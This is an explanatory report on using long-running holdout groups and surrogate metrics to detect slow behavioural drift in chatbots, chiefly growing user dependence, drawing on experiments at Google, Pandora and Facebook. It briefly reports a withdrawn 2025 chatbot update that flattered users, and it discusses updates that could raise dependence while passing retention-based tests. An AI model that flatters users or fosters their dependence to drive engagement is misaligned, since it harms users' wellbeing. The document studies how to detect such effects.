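# Long-term holdout experiments for detecting slow behavioral drift in chatbots

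## How chatbots are tested and what a holdout is

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who don't receive new changes to a product, so that the company can compare them with everyone else. For a chatbot, the holdout group would keep using an older version of the assistant, called the frozen version, while other users received each update as it came out. After a year, the company could compare the two groups to measure the combined effect of the year's updates on users. Companies usually evaluate updates one at a time and over much shorter periods.

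### How a chatbot changes

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT consists of a language model plus the instructions, memory and features around it, and the company can change any of these.

The deepest changes come from post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after withdrawing an April 2025 update that flattered users, describes the steps. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of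 each signal shapes how the assistant behaves. One release often combines many small adjustments that staff first tested separately.

A quicker way to change a chatbot's behavior is to edit its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message, because this requires no training. In April 2025, OpenAI edited the prompt on a Sunday night to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, then began restoring the previous model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In January 2026, it updated the system prompt to make ChatGPT's default personality more conversational, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

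Memory, a store of details from a user's earlier conversations, changes the assistant separately for each person. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a version that updates automatically, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. The replies a user gets can therefore change without a new release. In October 2026, some paying users in the United States also gained the ability to exchange text messages with a "dot", an agent that works on tasks between conversations and sometimes texts first. This feature could easily change how often someone returns to ChatGPT, even if the model stays the same.

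In October 2026, OpenAI announced 19 separate changes to ChatGPT on 14 different days. Many of them matter little here, such as a new payment method in Vietnam. The model behind everyday chat changes less often. OpenAI's release notes and model notes show nine changes to that model or its default personality between January 22 and October 7, 2026, and Europa Press's *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026) reported a tenth on November 24. That is about one change every five weeks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) had already described ChatGPT's default model as "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people".

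### The checks before release

In 2025, OpenAI described how it tests new models. Staff run offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, with no users involved. Experienced employees also talk with the model at length to catch problems that the scores miss, which the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI runs safety tests too, but at that time the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety report for October's chat models, has sections on deceiving users and on mental health. The mental health tests use simulated users who try to draw out bad replies.

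Once a model looks like an improvement and has been through safety checks, OpenAI gives it to a small number of real users in an A/B test. The company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side replies people prefer, and usage patterns. Of the routine checks, only this one measures how ordinary users respond, so it is the natural starting point for anyone worried about how an assistant affects people.

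### What an A/B test measures

An A/B test randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. Suppose a company randomly assigns 200,000 users to either the old or the new version. Because the assignment is random, the two groups will be alike on average in age, occupation and how much they like chatbots, and also in traits nobody recorded. If the groups later behave differently by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

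Say the company cares about weekly retention, the share of users who come back within a week. In the old-version group, 60,000 of 100,000 people return, or 60.0 percent. In the new-version group, 60,600 return, or 60.6 percent. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.6 percentage points.

Two groups on the same version would differ a little as well, and the standard error measures how much. Here it is

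√(0.600 × 0.400 / 100,000 + 0.606 × 0.394 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. Going about two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.0 points. Zero lies outside it, so the company would probably conclude that the new version brings a few more people back. With a tenth as many users and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.8 to 2.0, and the company would have learned very little.

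The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that an experiment of a given size has a good chance of detecting, conventionally 80%. It is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.6 points for the larger test above and 1.9 points for the smaller one. To detect an effect half as big, the company needs four times as many users.

Retention is a realistic example because OpenAI pays attention to it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company plays down time spent and clicks as measures of success, but says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It takes a return as a sign that they found ChatGPT useful.

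### What a holdout adds

When a new version wins an ordinary A/B test, everybody gets it, so nobody is left on the old version to compare with. A holdout keeps some users on the old version so that the comparison can continue. Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* describes how the company sets aside some users, typically 1 to 5 percent, and withholds every new feature in some area of the product from them over successive releases.

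A holdout lasts longer than an A/B test and withholds a series of changes from a group of users instead of a single change. Statsig, an experimentation company that OpenAI bought in 2025, says in its glossary entry *Hold-Out* that holdouts usually last for weeks or months after the main experiment ends. Detecting slow effects on people would require a persistent holdout, which runs for many months or years.

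A holdout also uses a different baseline, which may be the most important difference for detecting slow change. When a company compares each update only with the version just before it, it uses a rolling baseline, which moves forward with every release. For example, in January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that one of its models spent reasoning at the standard setting, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. On February 3 it made another small cut, based on testing. A test of the second cut would naturally compare it with January's already shortened setting. A holdout begun in December would have measured both cuts against the original setting. It would also have included the effect of a different setting that OpenAI accidentally lowered in January and corrected on February 4.

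In principle, if engagement in the holdout is 3 percent lower than among everyone else, the year's changes together raised engagement by about 3 percent. If it is higher, the changes made the product worse. Spotify says it has found, through its holdouts, cases where changes that did well in separate tests did harm when combined.

Spotify gives the example of a 2 percent holdout in a product with 10 million monthly users, or 200,000 people, and says this is enough to detect substantial cumulative effects but not small ones. For weekly retention of around 60 percent, the arithmetic above gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.3 percentage points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdout because it is so much smaller than the comparison group of 9.8 million users.

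Those other users are also a slightly flawed comparison group, because at any moment many of them are receiving changes that the company will later reject. Datadog, which sells monitoring and testing software, describes adding another group of 1 to 5 percent of users who take part in no tests and receive only the winning versions. Comparing that group with the holdout isolates the effect of the changes the company shipped.

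In a chatbot holdout, the company freezes the assistant, meaning the model, the system prompt and the features around them. Companies don't normally keep old models running for long. OpenAI says that a model will generally stay available in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor appears, so a one-year holdout would need an exception. During such a period, paying users can sometimes pick the old model in their settings, but they aren't a holdout group because nobody assigned them at random. Users who seek out the old model probably differ from those who don't, quite possibly in how attached they are to it.

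Memory is harder to freeze than a model. The company could keep the old memory software, but the stored details about each user would still accumulate, so the assistant would change over the year even for users on the frozen version. Wiping those details regularly would prevent this, but would leave the holdout group with an assistant that remembers less than the one they started with.

### Changes in the assistant and changes in the person

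Two things can change slowly when someone uses a chatbot for a year, and one of them is the assistant. Assistant drift is gradual change in how the assistant behaves, across updates or as its memory of a user grows. For example, a man might make the same request for a dinner recipe every Sunday. In January, the assistant gives him only the recipe. By December, after a dozen updates, it also compliments his cooking and offers to plan the rest of the week.

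The user can also change. User learning is a lasting change in a user's behavior caused by repeated exposure to a version of the chatbot. For example, a woman starts out writing her own work emails and asking the chatbot to check them. Six months later, she pastes in the emails she receives and asks for a reply. The chatbot may not have changed at all, but she has learned what it can do and has got used to not writing the first draft.

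Changes in the assistant and changes in users' habits influence each other. For example, when an assistant offers to write the whole email, people will learn to let it. A plain comparison between a holdout and everyone else measures the combined effect of the updates, and separating the two kinds of change requires a more elaborate design. The distinction affects what a company can do about a bad result, because restoring the old version undoes assistant drift, but users may keep habits they formed with the new version.

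### What counts as dependence

The slow change at issue is growing dependence. Dependence is a continued or growing need for the assistant that exceeds the benefit or pleasure it gives. One sign of dependence is distress at losing the assistant.

A person depends on a chatbot when her need for it grows while the benefit shrinks, as when she talks to it every night, says that it no longer cheers her up, and still talks to it for longer each month. Heavy use alone doesn't amount to dependence. A translator may spend six hours a day with a chatbot because the work requires it, and not miss it after work ends on Friday. A blind man who has a chatbot read his post to him relies on it a great deal, but this isn't dependence either, because what he gets from it matches how much he needs it. He would still have good reason to be upset if it vanished, so distress at losing a chatbot is a sign of dependence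 but isn't enough to establish it.

All of these people return every week, so they all count the same toward retention. OpenAI has more specific tools. It says that since October 2025 its Model Spec has discouraged language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In a safety report on GPT-5 from the same period, OpenAI introduced an "Emotional Reliance" test, which checks whether the model's replies break its rules on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. The test doesn't follow users over time to see whether they come to need the assistant more. It also covers only emotional attachment, though a person can become dependent on a chatbot for drafting, deciding or remembering too.

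If every update to an assistant passed its own test but the assistant still slowly made people more dependent on it, could the company detect this with a persistent holdout? If so, what would the experiment cost, and could people outside the company rely on the result?

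## Why a short test can mislead

A company has little reason to run a year-long holdout unless its ordinary A/B tests can mislead it. Those tests are usually short. At a workshop that informed *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), experts from 15 online platforms put the typical length at between three days and three months. In a 2019 survey of 13 organizations, most tests lasted two weeks or less. When a test ends, users may still be adapting to the new version, and the effect of a single update may be too small to detect anyway.

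### Immediate effects and user learning

On the first day with a new version, people behave differently because the assistant is different. Three months later, they may also behave differently because they themselves have changed. Working at Microsoft, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, separated the two. In slightly simplified form,

effect after time t = τ + δ(t).

The immediate effect, τ (tau), is the difference the new version makes to people who have only just started using it. User learning, δ(t) (delta), is the extra difference that comes from having used it for a time t. It starts at zero. If people eventually settle into stable habits, δ(t) levels off at some value δ∞, so that

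long-run effect = τ + δ∞.

A test that stops after two weeks captures τ plus two weeks of learning, and misses whatever learning comes later.

The table shows this effect for three invented chatbot updates. The outcome is the percentage change in messages per user. User learning follows the curve δ(t) = δ∞(1 − e^(−t/s)), which reaches about 63 percent of its final value, δ∞, after time s.

| Update | Immediate effect | Eventual user learning | s | Effect at two weeks | Long-run effect | Two-week result |
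|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: people play with a new voice, then lose interest | +4.0 | −3.0 | 4 weeks | +2.8 | +1.0 | Too large |
| Slow adoption: people gradually discover that the assistant can now handle spreadsheets | +0.5 | +3.5 | 10 weeks | +1.1 | +4.0 | Too small |
| Habit formation: fuller answers need fewer follow-up questions, but people start bringing more of their tasks | −1.0 | +3.0 | 20 weeks | −0.7 | +2.0 | Wrong sign |

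The habit-forming update is the worrying one because, after two weeks, the company sees slightly less use and might conclude that the update makes people more self-reliant. The company could make the same mistake if it measured a dependence score instead of counting messages.

Short tests rarely seem to give results with the wrong sign. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, looked for Microsoft experiments in which novelty or slow adoption had turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction, and found none. They also warn against reading trends into the first few days, because even if a change does nothing, the first day's result has a 67 percent chance of falling outside the 95 percent bounds that apply at the end of a three-week test. Most participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that reversals are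 uncommon, though they named exceptions, including changes to how a platform judges the quality of its content.

Changes in size are much more common, especially for retention. Workshop participants reported that when a social media company changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users can take around a month to reach half its final size. If such an effect starts at zero and follows the curve above, a two-week test will measure a little under 30 percent of it.

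User learning can also outlast the version that caused it. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Bing experiment in which a bug gave some users a very bad experience. Three months after the experiment, those users still hadn't fully returned to their earlier behavior.

It's unclear how far these findings apply to dependence, because nearly all the evidence concerns clicks, visits and revenue. Sigerson and colleagues also note that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies tend to reserve long experiments for their biggest changes, so little is known about ordinary ones. Still, if dependence behaves like retention, a short test is more likely to underestimate an effect than to get its direction wrong.

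### Metrics that rise when quality falls

A test can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing. In another Bing experiment, a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent, both of which Bing's management wanted to increase.

Kohavi and colleagues explain why. People who didn't find what they wanted had to search again, and the advertisements looked more relevant next to bad results, so people clicked on them more. To find a better metric, they split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

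queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session.

A good search engine answers the question quickly, so queries per session should generally fall, as long as people find what they need. In an experiment, the company sets the number of users in each group. The remaining metric is sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues recommend increasing because satisfied users come back more often.

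Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment on Microsoft's msn.com homepage in which engineers replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28 percent, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day. People probably kept clicking because they expected their usual email page. The team stopped the experiment early to avoid annoying users further.

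A chatbot that misunderstands people will also get more messages, because they have to rephrase their requests. OpenAI avoids this problem by preferring return visits to time spent as a measure, much as Bing does with sessions per user. Return visits don't help detect dependence, though, because dependent users come back too.

Running the test for longer doesn't fix this either. Bing's problem would eventually have corrected itself, because frustrated users leave and the number of sessions falls. But dependent users stay, so an update that fosters dependence might look better the longer the company tracks retention. A holdout meant to detect dependence has to measure it directly, for example with a questionnaire.

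### Twelve updates that each pass

Suppose a company does measure dependence in every test. Over a year it ships twelve updates, and each one raises the average dependence score by 0.005 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary between people. The company tests each update against a rolling baseline, with 100,000 users in each group.

Whether a test of that size can detect such an effect follows from the standard error. For the difference between two group averages, measured in SD, the standard error is √(2/n), where n is the number of users per group. The minimum detectable effect, d, is again about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance at the 5 percent level, and another 0.84 to get past that threshold 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). So

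d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and therefore n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d².

With 100,000 users per group, the minimum detectable effect is √(16/100,000), or about 0.013 SD. Each update's effect is less than half that size, so the update will usually pass the test. To detect an effect of 0.005 SD reliably, the company would need 16/0.005² = 640,000 users per group for every test.

By the end of the year, the twelve updates have raised dependence by 12 × 0.005 = 0.06 SD. A comparison with a frozen version from the start of the year could detect this with 16/0.06², or about 4,400 users per group. The effect is twelve times as large as that of a single update, so the test needs only 1/144 as many users.

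Each update still has about a one-in-five chance of producing a significant increase in its own test, so two or three of the twelve would do so in a typical year. Even if the company blocks those and ships the rest, dependence rises by nearly 0.05 SD.

The company could also add up the twelve estimates. The standard error of the sum is √12 × √(2/100,000), or about 0.0155 SD, so a total of 0.06 SD would be easy to detect. This needs no holdout, but it needs dependence scores from 2.4 million people, compared with about 8,900 for the frozen-version comparison. It also counts only the effect each update had during its own short test, so it misses any later user learning.

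The example assumes that the effects add up and all have the same sign, but neither is certain. Spotify's holdouts have revealed changes that did well separately but caused harm together, so the combined effect can differ from the sum of the individual effects. And if each update were equally likely to raise or lower dependence by 0.005 SD, the typical total after twelve updates would be only √12 × 0.005, or about 0.017 SD. Detecting that would take about 53,000 users per group.

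A company chooses all its updates by similar criteria, which is some reason to expect their effects to have the same sign. If dependent users return more often and the company favors updates that bring people back, it will tend to pick updates that increase dependence, without anyone intending it. Training the assistant to discourage emotional reliance counteracts this tendency.

An increase of 0.06 SD is small for any one person, moving someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. But suppose scores follow a bell curve, everyone's score rises equally, and people more than 2 SD above the original average are in serious trouble. The share in serious trouble would grow from about 2.3 to 2.6 percent, or roughly 340,000 more people per 100 million users.

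### Predicting the long run with surrogate metrics

Long experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to predict their results. One is to use a surrogate metric, a quantity measured early that predicts a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, sometimes use tumor size as a surrogate for survival.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one prediction. The method needs a short experiment, which shows how a new version changes the surrogates, and older records, which show how the same surrogates relate to the long-term outcome. The older records needn't show which version anyone had. The researcher uses them to build a formula that predicts the outcome from the surrogates, then applies it to everyone in the experiment and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

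In the simplest case, predicting the long-term effect takes one multiplication. Suppose a new version leads to 0.2 more late-night conversations per week, and in the older records each additional weekly late-night conversation is associated with a dependence score 0.05 SD higher a year later. The predicted effect on dependence after a year is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 SD.

The prediction is correct only under three conditions. The first is that the groups in the experiment are comparable, which random assignment ensures, but the other two are much harder to meet.

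Surrogacy requires that, given a person's surrogates and background, knowing which version they used doesn't help predict the outcome any further. This fails if the new version also increases dependence in a way the surrogates miss, for instance by making more of people's daytime decisions for them. It can also fail if something unrecorded affects both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, loneliness may lead people both to talk to chatbots at night and to become dependent on them. A version that only gets contented people to chat later in the evening would then look more dangerous than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

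Comparability requires that the surrogates predict the outcome equally well in the older records and in the experiment. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. If the older advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A formula based on those clicks would overestimate purchases from a clickbait advertisement. Likewise, records from a chatbot that waited for people to write may be of little use for predicting outcomes with one that texts first.

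A researcher can't test whether the conditions hold with only these two sets of data, because they include nobody whose version and long-term outcome are both known. Athey and colleagues could check their method on a California job-training program because the participants' employment records covered nine years. Their estimate from six quarters of data was close to the measured long-run effect on employment, and its standard error was 35 percent smaller.

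The approach has been less successful in development economics. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried it on nine long trials and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average. That error would be tolerable for a large effect, but it is nearly as big as the full year's increase in the twelve-update example.

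Errors can also go the other way. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that people in the older records may have received further treatments later, and the formula will attribute the effects of those treatments to the early surrogates. Chatbot records are likely to have this problem because users keep receiving updates.

Netflix has probably published the most relevant test for online products. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of 200 past A/B tests to predict each test's result after 63 days. The tests included 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. The surrogates were the early daily values of the outcome being predicted.

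The prediction and the actual 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. But always answering "no clear effect" would have been right about 79 percent of the time, because that share of the 63-day results weren't significant in either direction. When the prediction supported launching a version, the 63-day result did too in 79 percent of cases. The prediction identified 65 percent of the versions that the 63-day data supported launching. None of the versions it supported turned out to be significantly harmful to the metric.

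This trade-off suits Netflix, which can run many more short tests in the time it saves, but anyone looking for a slow harm would want to miss far fewer than a third of the real effects. The prediction was also fairly easy, because the outcome was an average over all 63 days and the 14 days used to predict it made up 22 percent of that period. A year-end dependence score may have no comparable early measure, because few people will have become dependent in two weeks.

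### Extrapolating from the test itself

A standard surrogate index estimates what happens after a short treatment ends, as with job training, but a chatbot update stays in place. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, a study of the social network WeChat, deals with treatments that continue. Its method uses the short experiment to learn how people's behavior in one period predicts their behavior in the next while they stay on the same version. It then chains these predictions together to estimate behavior in later periods.

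In two experiments with over a million users each, this method reduced bias by an average of 59.8 percent compared with two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. The method relies on a stronger form of surrogacy, in which earlier exposure can affect later outcomes only through what the company measured in between. If someone is slowly losing confidence in her own judgment and the company records only how often she logs in, the chain of predictions will miss it.

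Other methods estimate user learning directly and project it forward. Sadeghi and colleagues take the change in the new-version group since the start of the test and subtract the change in the old-version group over the same period. This removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a holiday. But if the new version has a bigger effect during exam season, the estimate will include that seasonal effect as if it were learning.

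*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a way around this that Google's researchers had already found. They compared long-term users of the new version with a one-day group, who normally get the old version and receive the new one for a single day.

Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, make fuller use of the fact that people join a test on different days. To estimate ten days of learning, they compare people on their eleventh day with people on their first, on the same date and with the same version. They repeat this for every pair of joining dates ten days apart and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The same kind of averaging gives the effect of the new version after each length of exposure. They then fit a curve of the form

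γ + αe^(−βt)

to those effects. The exponential term fades over time, so γ (gamma) is the estimated long-run effect.

Simionato and colleagues tested their method by adding artificial effects to 14 days of click data from 41,768 users. Its confidence intervals for user learning were half as wide as those from the Google approach and about a third as wide as those from the Microsoft approach. Its average error in the long-run effect was only slightly lower, at 0.13 compared with 0.15 for Google's approach and 0.16 for Microsoft's.

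These simulations favored the method because the artificial effects followed the exponential curve that the method assumes, and the researchers assigned joining dates at random. In a live test, the heaviest users tend to join first, so a comparison between early and late joiners may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups.

The bigger problem is that two weeks of data may fit very different long-term outcomes. In the habit-formation example, user learning has an eventual size of 3 points and an s of 20 weeks. Another update might have learning with an eventual size of 0.75 points and an s of 5 weeks. After two weeks, learning would have reached about 0.29 points for the first update and 0.25 for the second, which would be very hard to tell apart. After a year, it would have reached 2.8 and 0.75 points.

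The 2026 paper also identifies a problem with both long and short tests, which is that averages over active users leave out the people who quit. In one set of simulations, a new version raised clicks per active user in the first week and had almost no long-run effect on that average, but it drove people away, so the total value from all users fell. Averages over active users could also overstate or understate an update's effect on dependence. If the update drives off casual users, for example, average dependence among those who remain will rise even though nobody has become more dependent. To avoid these errors, a company has to follow everyone it originally assigned, including people who quit.

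### What a surrogate for dependence would require

A chatbot company might still hope to find a few early signs, or surrogates, that reliably predict dependence, and check every update for them. Sigerson and colleagues suggest that tweaks to a language model or its system prompt may pose much the same prediction problem as changes to a ranking algorithm. Their workshop's participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, because in ordinary usage records it's hard to separate the effect of a surrogate from the kind of person who shows it.

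To learn a formula from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the formula has surrogates, and they should resemble the changes it wants to judge. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) used 123 similar past tests at Netflix to evaluate a new metric for the company's experiments. Google, by contrast, had so few long studies of advertising, most about three months long, that Hohnhold and colleagues describe working with "extremely small data".

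To study dependence, the experiments would also have to measure it at the end. A company may have years of A/B tests with detailed records of messages and return visits, but if nobody measured dependence, the company can't use them to learn which early changes lead to it. Using long-term retention instead would bring back the original problem, since retention doesn't distinguish dependent users from satisfied ones.

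Even a good surrogate can stop working once a company starts to act on it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. If the platform starts sending notifications every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but the old prediction will no longer hold. Similarly, if a chatbot company discourages late-night conversations because they predict dependence, the same people might talk to the assistant just as much in the morning. The company would need another long experiment to find out whether this had happened.

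## Long experiments on search engines, radio and social media

The best-documented long experiments on web products concern advertising. A company can easily turn the number of ads up or down, and people take time to react. A listener whose internet radio station doubles its ads probably won't switch it off that day, but may be listening to something else six months later.

### Google's search ads

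In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Google researchers Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) studied whether the ads people see today change how they respond to ads later. People who keep seeing irrelevant ads learn to ignore them, which is called ads blindness. The opposite, ads sightedness, happens when good ads make people more willing to click.

To measure this kind of user learning, Hohnhold and colleagues had to separate it from the immediate effect of showing different ads. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it varies with the seasons and with other changes to the system. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this variation with statistical models, so they changed the design of the experiment.

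Their first solution was the post-period, when both groups get the same version after the experiment ends. A similar pre-period before the experiment shows whether the groups start out alike.

Suppose that people who see the usual number of ads click on 10.0 percent of them, while people who see extra ads click on only 8.0 percent. This gap doesn't show how much users have learned, because the extra ads may be less relevant. After three months, Google shows both groups the usual number of ads. The first group still clicks on 10.0 percent, but the second now clicks on 9.5 percent. Both groups now see the same kind of page, so the remaining gap must come from the users. The extra ads have made the second group about 5 percent less likely to click on an ad.

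The drawback is that the company can't measure user learning until the experiment is over. People may also start to lose their new habits once they return to the old version, so a long post-period would measure an effect that is already fading.

The one-day group gets the new version for a single day, which lets Google see results while the experiment is still running. In the same example, the one-day group might click on 8.4 percent of ads on day 60, while the long-term group clicks on 8.0 percent. Both groups see the new version on the same date, so a holiday or another change to the system affects them equally. The long-term group's click rate is about 5 percent lower because its members have had 60 days to learn. The next day, Google randomly draws a new one-day group from the users on the old version and repeats the comparison.

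Sadeghi and colleagues say that this design requires significant changes to a company's testing system and a large pool of users at the start. Teams therefore tend to use it only for the few experiments in which they already suspect user learning.

Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results of ten changes to how many ads Google showed or how it ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved toward a new level and flattened out. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well, although the final levels differed.

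A shared learning rate makes prediction much easier. In the notation of the previous section, all ten changes have the same s. If s were six weeks, learning would reach 28 percent of its final size after two weeks, so Google could estimate the long-run value by multiplying a two-week measurement by about 3.5. Google could estimate the shared rate only because it had already run long experiments on similar changes.

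The curves also average over whole groups of users, so a smooth decline could result from everyone clicking on ads slightly less or from a few people stopping entirely. This difference would matter a great deal for dependence on chatbots, which may affect a small minority severely.

The researchers used these studies, which usually lasted about three months, to build a model that predicts user learning from ad quality, meaning the relevance of the ads and the quality of the pages they link to. The model worked for many changes to the ad system, but the researchers found changes to the design of the results page much harder to model.

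Based on these findings, Google changed the formula that decides which ads appear in 2011 to give more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking. The researchers also found strong learning effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for both users and the business. A short test would probably have favored more ads, because they raise revenue immediately, before users learn to ignore them.

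Other companies face the same conflict. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments on how LinkedIn members' behavior changes over time under different ads. The paper treats revenue and engagement as goals that often conflict.

### Pandora's audio ads

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service that plays ads between songs. The experiment covered almost 35 million listeners and ran for 21 months, from June 2014 to April 2016. A three-month experiment would have been too short.

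Pandora randomly assigned 1 percent of its listeners to each of nine groups, and another 10 percent to a control group with the usual ads. The nine groups heard three, four or six ad breaks per hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Each listener stayed in the same group throughout. New listeners joined the groups in the same proportions, and Pandora phased in the different ad loads over six weeks in case a sudden jump annoyed people.

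Listeners didn't hear as many ads as the design intended, partly because Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser for a slot. The group with the fewest ads heard an average of 2.7 per hour, the control group heard 3.6, and the group with the most heard 5.0.

Playing 10 percent more ads reduced listening time by about 0.2 percent in the first month and about 0.7 percent by the end of the experiment. The reduction in the number of days people listened grew from about 0.25 to 0.76 percent. Goli and colleagues conclude that an experiment lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

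The effect mostly stopped growing after 12 to 15 months. An exponential curve reaches 95 percent of its final value after three times s, which suggests that s was four or five months here. That is close to the 20 weeks in the invented habit-formation example above, which may have seemed slow.

In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9 percent fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8 percent more. Across all the groups, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by 2.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.9 to 2.3 percent. With 350,000 listeners instead of 35 million, the interval would have been ten times as wide and would have included zero.

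The extra ads reduced listening mainly because people listened on fewer days, which accounted for 42 percent of the decline, or didn't listen at all in the final month, which accounted for 40 percent. Shorter listening on active days accounted for only about 18 percent. An experimenter who measured only how long people listened once they had opened the app would have missed most of the effect.

Pandora's data also show how far off estimates of long-run effects can be without an experiment. Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to the 18 million people in the control group, who heard different numbers of ads for reasons such as their age and where they lived. The simplest method gave a 3.5 percent drop in listening for each additional ad per hour. Adjusting for past listening, age and zip code raised the estimate to 6.3 percent, and a more elaborate method gave 11.5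 percent, over five times the experimental result. The large sample made these estimates look precise.

One cause of the error was that heavy listening reduced the number of ads. Advertisers often limit how many times a day a person can hear an ad, so people who listened for many hours sometimes used up their ads and got more music instead. It then looked as if fewer ads had made them listen more. The non-experimental methods also got the direction wrong for paid subscriptions, since more ads appeared to put people off subscribing. In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by about 0.14 percentage points, presumably because people paid to get rid of the ads.

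A later Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024), varied the number of ads for more than seven million people over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, which suggests that the earlier slow response was not a chance result. The effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months. People may decide whether to pay after a few weeks of irritating ads, but they seem to take much longer to change how often they listen.

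### Facebook's notifications

The early result at Pandora had the right sign but the wrong size. In a 2023 post for *Analytics at Meta*, Meta data scientists described a year-long Facebook experiment on notifications in which the effect changed sign.

Facebook sent some users only the few notifications it expected them to find most relevant. These users visited Facebook less at first. The team suspected that people who were happier with their notifications would eventually use Facebook more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and by the end, people who got fewer notifications were using Facebook more than those who got the normal number.

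If the team had stopped after a few weeks, it would have concluded that Facebook had to choose between satisfied users and frequent visits. This is one of the rare published cases in which running an experiment longer reversed its early conclusion. It may not be typical, because a company has more reason to publicize an experiment that ends well for both the company and its users than one that ends badly for its users.

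The data scientists attribute the recovery to less disruption, which they say led people to open Facebook more often on their own. Those people may have come to like Facebook more, or they may have got into the habit of checking it without a prompt. Visit counts can't distinguish between these explanations, though the team also reported that satisfaction rose.

An app can drop some notifications without losing visits, because they reach people who would have opened it anyway. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram moved from a model that predicted how likely people were to click on notifications to choosing notifications by how much they changed people's behavior. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

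### Facebook users who never see ads

Facebook has also run one of the longest known holdouts. Since 2013, it has kept a random group of users from seeing ads in their news feeds. In 2022, the group included 0.5 percent of Facebook's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people. The company uses the group to check that its systems are working as expected, according to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024).

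Facebook assigns people to a group when they open an account, by applying a fixed mathematical function to their user number, and they stay in that group as long as they use the account. People in the no-ads group have therefore never had ads in their news feeds, although they may see a few elsewhere on the site. They don't know they are in a special group.

This holdout is much easier to maintain than a chatbot holdout would be, because it withholds one feature rather than a year's worth of updates. A news feed without ads means much the same thing in 2022 as it did in 2013, and the company doesn't have to keep nine-year-old software running to provide one. The ads everyone else sees have changed over the years, so the comparison captures the effect of Facebook's advertising as it developed.

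Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the holdout to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to users. Between March 25 and April 7, 2022, they surveyed users in 13 countries, including the United States, Mexico, Germany and Japan. They asked each person whether they would stop using Facebook for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $5 and $100. Later, a small random share of those who said yes received a real offer.

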